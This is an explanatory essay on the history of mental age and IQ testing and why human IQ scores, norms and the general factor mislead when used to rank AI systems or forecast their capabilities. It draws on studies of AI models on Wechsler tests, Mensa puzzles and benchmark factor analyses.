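# Why mental-age and IQ comparisons mislead forecasts of AI capabilities

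## What a mental age or an IQ says about a person

Mental age and the intelligence quotient (IQ) both report how a person did on an intelligence test by comparing them with other people. A mental age is the age at which the average child scores as well as the person tested, so a six-year-old who does as well as the average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight. An IQ is a test score scaled so that the mean in a human population is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is 15. Psychologists developed both in the early 20th century, at first for schoolchildren. In the 2020s the vocabulary spread to artificial intelligence (AI). People describe a system as working at the level of a high-school student, or give it an IQ, and some forecasters use such labels to predict when AI will reach future capabilities. How well this can work depends on what the labels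 mean when applied to people.

### Mental age

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction named a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission required an examination before any child could move to a special class, but did not specify its contents. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon devised one, and by 1908 they had sorted their tests by age. They expected a three-year-old to point to nose, eyes and mouth, a seven-year-old to copy a diamond and repeat five digits, and a ten-year-old to recite the months in order.

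*The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), the English translation of Binet and Simon's papers, gives a rule for turning a child's test results into a mental age. The child starts at the highest age for which he passes all the tests, with one failure allowed. Five passes beyond that level add a year, and ten add two. In their example, Jean, aged nine, fails two of the tests for age nine and two of the tests for age ten, so he starts at eight. He passes three tests at each of those ages, and these six passes add a year, giving him a mental age of nine.

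They insisted that this rule was arbitrary. Placing a child by height takes only a table of average heights. Placing a child by intelligence is harder because the same child is behind on some tests and ahead on others, so even the original mental age summarized an uneven record. A different rule for combining the tests would give "quite different results". When ten nine-year-olds took the tests for ages nine and ten, they failed 6 of 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 14 of 50 at the ten-year tests, and different children failed different tests.

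Mental age worked fairly well as a summary. Of 203 Paris schoolchildren between three and twelve, 103 tested exactly at their own age, 44 ahead of it and 56 behind. Only 14 were ahead or behind by at least two years.

### From a ratio to a position

A lag of one year is a more serious matter at four than at twelve. The German psychologist William Stern therefore divided mental age by actual age. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, explained that he wanted "a kind of intellectual constant", a number that would stay put while the child's performance rose with the years. Multiplied by 100, the ratio is the original IQ:

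IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. A five-year-old with a mental age of four has an IQ of 80. If that IQ stays constant, then at age ten the child will have a mental age of eight, and the gap between mental age and actual age will have grown from one year to two.

The ratio breaks down for adults. Test scores climb steeply through childhood and then level off. If they levelled off at 16, a perfectly average person would have an IQ of 100 at 16 and of 50 at 32. Modern tests drop the division for this reason and report a position among people of about the same age:

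IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − mean score of the age group) ÷ standard deviation of the age group

Suppose the age group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 9. Someone who scores 62 is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, has an IQ of 120, and outscores about nine in ten of the group.

The mean and standard deviation come from norming, which is giving a test to a large human sample so that later scores can be read as positions in that population. *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, by the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen in Scientific American, describes the most common IQ test, the Wechsler adult scale. The scale's third edition has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests, and its norms come from 2,450 Americans.

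Because IQ scores are normed, they give a test-taker's position relative to a sample of people. The scale has no zero and no unit beyond the spread of human scores, so an IQ of 120 is not 20% more of anything than an IQ of 100. The position has its usual meaning only if the test-taker is enough like the people in the sample to reach a given score in roughly the same way.

### Why human scores go together

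A single number for a person is useful largely because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The strength of this tendency is measured by a correlation, which is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when either score exactly determines the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, summarises the human research and puts the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

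A correlation of 0.5 between two tests is a real but loose connection. People who score 130 on one test will average 115 on the other, half as far above the mean of 100. About a third of them will score more than 13 points away from 115.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many test scores. According to Ilić and Gignac's summary, it accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test performance. That percentage largely restates the size of the correlations. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, and one factor produces all of that correlation, then the factor accounts for 45% of the variance in each test. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest. The current standard model of human intelligence lists about 16 broad abilities below the general factor, including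 reasoning about unfamiliar problems, short-term memory, visual processing and speed.

The correlation between test scores is better established than its causes. A person takes all the tests with the same brain, so anything that helps or harms the brain as a whole (genes, nutrition, illness) will move many scores together. More schooling also improves a child's vocabulary, reading and arithmetic at once. One skill can help with others, as when a good reader picks up words and facts that are useful on other tests. Psychologists disagree about how much each explanation matters, and about whether the general factor corresponds to any one thing in the head. Whatever its cause, the factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, so another population could yield a different factor or none.

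### Three inferences from a mental age

A teacher who knows only that a girl has a mental age of eight can still make a decent guess at her untested abilities, what she will learn next, and how long it will take her.

The guess about untested abilities relies on correlations that come from the biology and schooling children share, and it can be badly wrong for an individual. Binet and Simon examined a six-year-old girl who failed two of the tests for age four, four of those for five and five of those for six. The rule could place her only at three, but they did not think she belonged there. She had an extremely weak memory, could not repeat sentences or digits correctly, and had reportedly had epileptic attacks. They regarded such cases as exceptions that ordinarily occur in abnormal children. They may well have been right about profiles that extreme, but milder unevenness appeared throughout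 their data, and they thought it "chimerical and absurd" to judge a child on any single test.

A test score can also mislead because it measures what a child can do in half an hour with an examiner, which is partly a different ability from working alone. Pupils in a special class, whose teachers had described them as very inattentive, crossed out as many letters in a printed text as ordinary pupils did, as long as an experimenter sat beside them. Binet and a colleague later found that the inattentive pupils' output fell when they worked among classmates without supervision.

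A mental age can help predict what a child will learn next only if children develop in a common order. Binet and Simon checked this directly. If the order of their age levels were wrong, some children would fail the level for a lower age but pass the level for a higher one. None of the 70 children whose answers they examined did this. The order held for whole batches of tests, but they found no sequence of single tests that fitted every child, and teaching could bring a skill forward by years. Children usually learned the days of the week by nine, but many six-year-olds in the Paris nursery schools knew them because a parent or teacher had taught them. Conversely, René, a seven-year-old who tested more than a year ahead of his age, failed most of the ten-year tests, chiefly for lack of instruction. He could not yet write and did not understand the word "sentence".

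Predicting how long a child will take to reach a given mental age requires the strongest assumption, that children develop at a fairly steady rate, so that a year of mental age corresponds to a predictable stretch of calendar time. Stern's constant is this assumption, and it allows the forecast that a five-year-old with an IQ of 80 will have a mental age of eight at age ten. But the steps in mental age are not equal even in childhood. In the Paris sample, nine-year-olds and ten-year-olds were hard to tell apart. In adulthood, the scale has no further steps. Illness or a change of school can also alter a child's rate of development between the test and the predicted date. Stern himself eventually became a sharp critic of IQ testing, according to the 2023 review *William Stern*.

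A test places the girl at a mental age of eight, but it doesn't measure how quickly she will reach ten. People know from watching many children grow up that those at the eight-year-old level reach the ten-year-old level in about two years.

### Machines with a different pattern

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early and famous account of the problem with applying these guesses to computers. In 1988 he observed that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled what happened when laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning roughly matched college freshmen in quality and speed. Robots running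 the best control software took hours to find and lift a handful of blocks and often failed, performing well below a six-month-old baby. No single mental age describes such a machine. The average of a freshman's age and an infant's is about nine years, but the machine did not perform like a nine-year-old at either kind of task.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain do this work superbly. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. It feels hard because the brain is badly organised for it. Moravec offered this explanation in hindsight, to make sense of a surprise, and no one could have used it to predict exactly where machines would be weak. But it gives a reason to doubt that what is hard for people is hard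 in general.

A capability profile is a list of how well a system does on each of several abilities or kinds of task. Jaggedness is the degree to which a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the usual human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) that people have uneven profiles too, so they use aggregates of people as the baseline. A system with the same pattern as that baseline counts as smooth, whatever its overall level. Strengths matter most when they involve a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. An average over many abilities can hide such a capability.

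The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) that first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). The frontier separates tasks where AI help improves people's work from tasks where it makes the work worse. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides. In the experiment, 758 consultants worked either without AI or with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a task outside it, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without AI. The researchers picked that task because they expected GPT-4 to do badly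 on it, so the experiment shows how a jagged frontier can harm people's work but doesn't measure how jagged the frontier is. It does show that even specialists working in their own field relied on the model where they should not have.

An AI system has no childhood, no human brain and no ordinary schooling, so a mental age or an IQ alone doesn't justify any of the teacher's three guesses about it. Forecasters would need separate evidence that tested abilities predict untested ones in AI systems, that these systems acquire abilities in the order children do, and that a system's present level helps predict how soon the next abilities will arrive.

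## What happens when AI systems take intelligence tests

Before an AI system can take an intelligence test, the testers have to convert the items into input the system accepts, decide which of its outputs count as answers, and choose a group of people to compare it with. The system's IQ depends on these choices. When a child takes the test, the test manual and the child's date of birth determine nearly all of them.

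### A database with the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, tested ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday knowledge from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Web users had supplied much of its content. Each entry joins two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn IsA deer". The test was the verbal part of a Wechsler scale for children between four and seven and a quarter. An examiner might ask what a house is, where you can find a penguin, or why people shake hands. (The publisher keeps the real items secret, so these examples are the researchers' own imitations.)

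The team wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn the items into database queries. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code identified a why-question and removed the first words. ConceptNet's language tools reduced the rest to "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer", and the code dropped "put" and "sunscreen", which "put sunscreen" already contained. It then scored every possible answer by multiplying the database, stored as a compressed matrix of concepts and their features, by the remaining concepts. Finally, it discarded answers whose relation did not suit a why-question and returned the highest-scoring one left, which was that sunscreen is used for "box". It gave a better answer to "Why do we shower?", which was that showering causes one to become clean.

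Small decisions in the code could change the answers. At first, the answer to almost every question about colour was "blue", so the team wrote a special routine for colours. For "Why do people shake hands?", a query containing only "shake hand" returned "thank", "flirt" and "meet friend". When the query also contained "shake" and "hand" separately, the top answer was "epileptic fit". The researchers made these choices using their imitation items and committed to them before running the real test, which is good practice, but the score still depends on both the database and the code.

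Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers by the manual. The norming tables convert the points on each subtest into a scaled score, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 among children of the same age. ConceptNet has no age, so the researchers had to assume one. The same answers earned a verbal IQ of 100 when scored as a four-year-old's, 88 as a five-year-old's, and 72 as a seven-year-old's.

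The score of 100 also depended on which subtests went into it. At an assumed age of four, ConceptNet's scaled scores were 13 for Vocabulary, 13 for Similarities (saying what two things have in common), 10 for Information, 7 for Word Reasoning (guessing a thing from clues) and 7 for Comprehension (mostly why-questions). An examiner computes verbal IQ from three of the five and has some freedom in choosing them. The standard three are Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary, which add up to 30, exactly the average for three subtests. The three worst add up to 24, which put ConceptNet at the 21st percentile of four-year-olds (an IQ of about 88), and the three best add up to 36, which put it at the 79th (an IQ of about 112). Swapping subtests could therefore lower its IQ as much as raising its assumed age by a year.

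A real child's scores could range from 7 to 13. ConceptNet's wrong answers were much less childlike. When the clues were that the male has a mane, that the animal lives in Africa and that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Asked what a saw is used for, it answered that an eye is used to see, because the language tools had parsed "saw" as the past tense of "see". Its scores were also fragile in a way that a child's are not. A minor update that added about 5% more concepts lowered its scaled score for Similarities from 19 to 13, a fall of two standard deviations.

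The researchers themselves refused to conclude that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, citing the variation among its subtest scores and "ordinary common sense". They offered the IQ score only as an objective way to evaluate and compare AI systems.

### The adult Wechsler test

By 2024, language models could take most of an adult test almost as written. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave the fourth edition of the adult Wechsler scale to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They put the manual's instructions and examples into prompts, added images for the six models that could process them, and had two clinical psychologists score the replies. They too had to choose an age group for comparison, and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

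Some of the adaptations helped the models. In the Digit Span subtest, a person hears a string of digits once and repeats it from memory, but a model still has the digits in its input while it writes the answer, so the task is closer to copying. Other adaptations hurt the models. For example, the team left in phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they could not hear or that they were listening.

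A full-scale IQ on this test combines four indices: verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed. The speed subtests require people to scan rows of symbols or copy them by hand as fast as they can. The researchers found no way to give these subtests to a language model and still make a valid comparison with human norms, so they could not compute a full-scale IQ for any model. They also dropped a perceptual subtest that involves arranging physical blocks, but the manual allows a substitute.

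The three remaining indices use the IQ scale. Here they are for three of the models, with a simple average that the researchers did not compute:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |

GPT-4o's IQ of 116 is higher than that of about six people in seven, but it combines very uneven scores. GPT-4o did better than 99.7% of people on the verbal index and worse than 99.7% on the perceptual index. It was at the 0.1st percentile for completing visual patterns and for naming what is missing from a picture. Someone who knew only its IQ would expect it to be fairly good at most things and superb at few. Gemini Flash's three scores average close to 100, the human mean, although none of them is within ten points of it.

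GPT-4o's verbal and perceptual scores differ by 83 points. The researchers report that 0.2% of the norming sample had an equally large gap. They give the same figure for models with gaps of 64 and 89 points, so 0.2% is probably the lowest percentage in the manual's table, and gaps like GPT-4o's may be rarer still. The index scores are also capped. The highest possible working-memory score is 150, so the model's real lead over people could be much larger.

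Even within a single index, scores can vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81 for perceptual reasoning combines a score at the 50th percentile on Figure Weights, which involves balancing scales with shapes of different weights, and one at the 0.1st percentile on naming what is missing from a picture.

### The same score reached in different ways

Programs can also reach a human-like score while doing very little of what people do. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe presented a program that could respond to three types of nonverbal question. Ohlsson and colleagues recount that it scored at or slightly above 100 on nine of twelve IQ tests from books and websites, although it is very unclear whether anyone had normed those tests carefully. The program could do nothing beyond those three types of question, whereas a person who scores 100 can also hold a conversation and find the way home.

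"IQ tests are not for machines, yet", a 2012 paper by Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo, later argued against measuring machines this way. They wanted tests derived from a formal theory of intelligence, whose scores would have meaning without comparison to a sample of people. Their objection is very strong against programs written for particular test items. In the 1960s T. G. Evans wrote one for visual analogies, and its versions scored between slightly below the median ninth-grader and slightly above the median twelfth-grader. If such labels measured general ability, they would imply that AI declined from high-school to nursery-school level in the fifty years between Evans's program and the ConceptNet study. The objection is harder to apply to language models, because their developers did not build them for one kind of puzzle.

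Even a broad system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of theory-of-mind tasks, which test the ability to work out what other people believe. Nine-year-olds solve about as many. In one task, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen inside, reads the label. The correct prediction is that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate.

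Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average. That standard is reasonable if the score is used to predict how the model will handle untested situations, because altering the bag changes the task very little. It would be harsh if the score were only meant to measure how often the model gets standard items right. In a later version of the study, published in 2024, Kosinski added controls in which the person's belief was true, and counted a task as solved only if the model got all eight variants right. The same GPT-3.5 model now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds. Under the stricter scoring, the older model no longer matched nine-year-olds, but its successor still showed a large improvement. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, describes a similar, newer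 test from Google DeepMind, which checks whether a model answers simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing scores across groups, called measurement invariance. In the simplest case, the score on each item depends on an underlying ability like this:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept reflects how easy the item is, and the loading is how strongly the score rises with the ability. Strong invariance requires the intercepts, loadings and noise to be the same for people and models, and a weaker form requires only equal loadings. Researchers can estimate these values separately from each group's answers, and a statistically significant difference counts against invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, argues that without this check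 nobody can interpret a model's test score as equivalent to a person's.

The adult Wechsler results suggest how badly the condition can fail. All ten models repeated nine digits forwards, the longest string on the test, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 achieve. This is evidence of a good memory in a person, but it did not distinguish the best of these models from the worst. One of them, the small model Gemini Nano, scored below 100 on both verbal ability and working memory. It could reverse only three digits, and it failed every item that required sorting letters and numbers. About 1% of people have a gap of six digits between their forward and backward spans.

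### Current IQ scores

The American journalist Maxim Lott runs TrackingAI, a site that gives more than 30 AI models an IQ test every week. It uses the online *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. The test has 35 visual patterns to complete in 25 minutes, each worth one point. It gives people scores only between 85 and 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

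In September 2026, according to a Chinese news article, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of GPT-6 Astra that worked from the images had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven runs. TrackingAI converts this to an IQ of 151, which is higher than the test can give a person. Lott continued the conversion past 145, so a model with 34 correct answers gets 148. The article's claim that only one person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 is based on the theoretical bell curve, not on how many people matched the models' score on this test.

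The low end of the scale has the same problem. In early 2024, one model solved six puzzles and got an IQ of 64, about what random guessing would earn. A random guesser has no reasoning ability, but this conversion gives it the IQ of a person with a serious intellectual impairment. Lott knew about the problem, and in *AIs ranked by IQ* (March 2024) he also reported how often each model would beat a random guesser, based on a million simulated guessers.

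The way Lott presented the puzzles also greatly affected the scores. ChatGPT-4 went from "unscoreable" to an IQ of 85 when he described the pictures in words. Mr Branding (2025) reproduced TrackingAI scores from June 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 had an IQ of 133 when it worked from words and 86 when it worked from pictures, a difference of more than three standard deviations on the same test. A person who describes a puzzle in words has already interpreted the picture and decided which features to mention.

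How a test is given can matter just as much when the test is designed for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The effect isn't unique to machines, since Binet's inattentive pupils also did much better with an experimenter beside them. But a human IQ test has a standard procedure, and its norms apply to people who took it that way.

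A model may also have seen the questions before, since the Mensa Norway puzzles are public and their answers could be in its training data. TrackingAI therefore runs a second test with unpublished items. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3, at its release in 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. Prior exposure could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

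Exposure can't explain most of the progress since then. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished test and Claude Fable 5 had scored 130, according to a Taiwanese report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). GPT-5.6 did as well on unpublished puzzles as o3 had on public ones, and it scored the same when it worked from pictures.

### Whether visual scores have caught up

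The best models can now do as well on Mensa-style pattern puzzles from pictures as from words. Their results on vision tasks in general are less consistent.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) followed up the adult Wechsler study with a new test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) benchmark. The human test had become useless for tracking progress because models scored at its ceiling on words and numbers and near its floor on pictures. The AIQ has 428 items in nine subtests. Its memory strings run to 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of eight or nine on the Wechsler.

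The researchers gave the test to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and six OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering an item correctly were over 50 times those of 1.5 Flash. The odds may make the difference sound larger than it feels in use. If 1.5 Flash got an item right half the time, 3.1 Pro would get it right about 98% of the time.

One pair of subtests isolates the effect of pictures. Both use the same equations about shapes balanced on scales, but one presents them in words and the other in drawings. Models quickly approached mastery of the written version but improved more slowly on the drawn one. They improved even more slowly at spotting what was missing from an image. The researchers suspect a limit in the models' architecture that more data and computation may not overcome, but they acknowledge that the slow progress also fits another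 explanation, that the training data may contain too little of the right visual material.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested still more basic skills, such as following a tangled line to its end or finding two identical shapes, with 388 questions that need little language. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot comparison it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. It scored 13.2% at connecting lines, against 89.5% for adults, but 66.7% at counting clusters, against 88.9%. A forecaster could take these results as a mental age below six, even though the same system was doing well on university-level questions with pictures. Models have improved a great deal since these results came out in January 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

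### The case for using human tests

Ohlsson and colleagues had good reasons for choosing a children's IQ test. Its publisher had normed it on about 1,700 children, and very few other tests measure young children's abilities so carefully. The questions are open-ended, so a program can't gain points by guessing from listed options. Above all, the researchers expected the test to expose weaknesses, and it did. ConceptNet's low Comprehension score revealed a specific problem with explaining why people do things, which was not apparent from its overall score of 100.

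The adult test was useful in the same way. It showed that models near the top of the human range on verbal tasks were very weak on visual ones, and it could show where they were improving. Claude 3 Opus scored at the 0.1st percentile for completing visual patterns, and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 25th. Between the two models, the score for balancing scales rose from the 0.1st percentile to the 50th, but the score for naming what was missing from a picture did not improve. A benchmark without human norms could have recorded the same gains in accuracy, but it could not have shown that the newer model balanced scales as well as the average young adult.

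The overall scores have defenders too. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that when a site called AI IQ began placing leading models on the human IQ scale in 2026, some commentators welcomed it as easier to follow than another table of benchmark results. Others replied that AI is "far too jagged" for one number. The defenders are right that such scores make progress easy to see. TrackingAI's scores rose from near chance to perfect in about two and a half years, and Lott, who had concluded in early 2024 that AI lacked humanlike general intelligence, wrote of a massive breakthrough later that year.

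The AIQ benchmark also uses scores this way, but without the comparison to humans. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues based its scale on the spread of results among AI models, so it can measure performance above the human ceiling, and a high score means that a model did well compared with other models.

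## Why one score can rank AI systems without placing them on a human scale

AI systems' scores look very uneven when compared with people's. GPT-4o, for example, outscored almost everyone on the verbal part of the adult Wechsler test and scored below almost everyone on the perceptual part. Yet an AI system that outscores other systems on one test usually outscores them on others too. Correlations like this are the main reason for giving a person a single score, but correlations among AI systems depend only on how those systems differ from one another, so they don't show weaknesses relative to people that all the systems share.

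### The general factor among AI systems

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models with the methods psychologists use on people. In March 2024 they downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing those that seemed too alike. The 12 tests covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, history and professional knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

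Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which models can answer without getting tired, so chance had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are narrow in the same way, and people's scores on them correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

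Ilić and Gignac doubted that their factor measured intelligence. An intelligence test should pose novel problems, and a language model's training data may include many similar ones. The factor could instead reflect achievement, meaning how much a model has learned that is useful on such tests. They called it "artificial general ability" to leave the question open.

Later studies also found one dominant dimension, but the share of variance it explained differed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal components, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and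 five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used a much wider mix of tests, which included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Its first component explained only about half the variance. The dimension seems to explain less as the tests become more varied, although the studies also differed in their models and methods.

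Researchers do not all agree that one dimension is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It also warns that covering AI abilities may require a different range of tests than covering human abilities.

### Samples of related models

Benchmark scores can correlate partly because the models in these studies were released at different times. Similarly, if a psychologist tests children aged four to twelve together and ignores their ages, vocabulary will correlate strongly with arithmetic, and both will correlate with shoe size, because all three increase with age. As Epoch AI acknowledges, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that span long periods.

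Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. A straight line may not capture the whole trend, and 19 models is a small sample, but release dates do not seem to explain most of the general factor.

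Krakauer also argued that the general factor hides specialised abilities that trade off against each other. After the first component was removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. These figures are weaker evidence of trade-offs than they seem, because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Some leftover correlations were clearly positive, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and these are more informative. Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened since late 2024 is based on only four models from that period.

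Many of the models on Hugging Face are also modified versions of a few originals. To reach their final sample, Ilić and Gignac used a crude test of ancestry, discarding models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their results hardly changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so near-copies probably did not create the general factor. But nearly all the models share a similar design and were trained on overlapping collections of internet text, which filtering can't correct for. Developers also work to raise scores on many well-known benchmarks at once. The correlations therefore describe the kind of system that companies were building at the time, and a different kind could have different correlations.

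*Position*, the paper against evaluating AI with human tests, suggests that the common factor might simply be a combination of model size and amount of training data. This partly fits the evidence from Ilić and Gignac's sample, where a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a weak, borderline significant second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude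 models scored highest on it. Models that score high on this component are good at long tasks with tools and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was thought to be prioritising. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting because, in a contingent world, a high general score is little help in predicting an ability that no developer has worked on.

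### A gap that correlations cannot show

Suppose that the general factor is real and strong. The equation for a single test item then gives a simple model of scores on whole tests:

score of system i on test j = offset of test j + loading of test j × general level of system i + remainder

A system's general level is the same on every test. The offset, or intercept, reflects how easy the test is for AI systems in general. The remainder covers chance and any special strength or weakness of that system on that test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a working model of this kind, which places each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale.

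Here are three invented systems. The scores use the IQ scale, so the average person gets 100 on every test. The picture test has two versions, and every AI system scores 60 points lower on the second, although people still average 100 on it.

| System | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pictures, version 1 | Pictures, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 86 | 26 |
| B | 110 | 100 | 112 | 52 |
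| C | 130 | 124 | 126 | 66 |

Vocabulary correlates at 0.98 with arithmetic and 0.99 with pictures, and arithmetic correlates at 0.94 with pictures. These figures are the same for both versions of the picture test, because a correlation depends only on how far each score is from its column's average. On version 1 the average is 108, and the distances are −22, 4 and 18. On version 2 every score is 60 points lower and so is the average, so the distances are the same. The studies of the general factor use correlations or standardised scores, so their results would show an equally strong factor with either version.

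The two versions differ greatly in how the systems compare with people. On version 1, the systems resemble three human candidates, one a little below average, one a little above and one excellent. On version 2, System C outscores about 98% of people at vocabulary but only about 1% at pictures. The 60-point change could have been 10 points or 200, and the arithmetic scores could have changed too. A strong general factor among AI systems is compatible with any pattern of gaps between those systems and people.

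The example also shows that a ranking is more robust than a position on the human scale. With version 2 of the picture test, System C averages 107 over its three tests, above the human mean. If the battery contained two such picture tests, C would average 97, below the human mean, but it would still rank first and A would still rank last. Real averages depend on similar choices. *Position* points out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry.

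### The same argument with real systems

Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong general factor in AI systems' test scores, even though the pattern of what the systems found difficult was unlike that of people. They adapted three psychological tests for AI systems and gave them to ten models and a few people. One was a matrix test, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. It had a picture version and a text version. People averaged 81% on the picture version, according to an earlier study, but nine people who took the text version averaged about 44%. The models tended to do better with text. Because the text and picture items were different, the size of the reversal is uncertain.

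In another test, the test-taker has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people did well, and they made almost no mistakes when the researchers gave them a record of their previous moves, so their main difficulty had been remembering. The models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score in one picture condition rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

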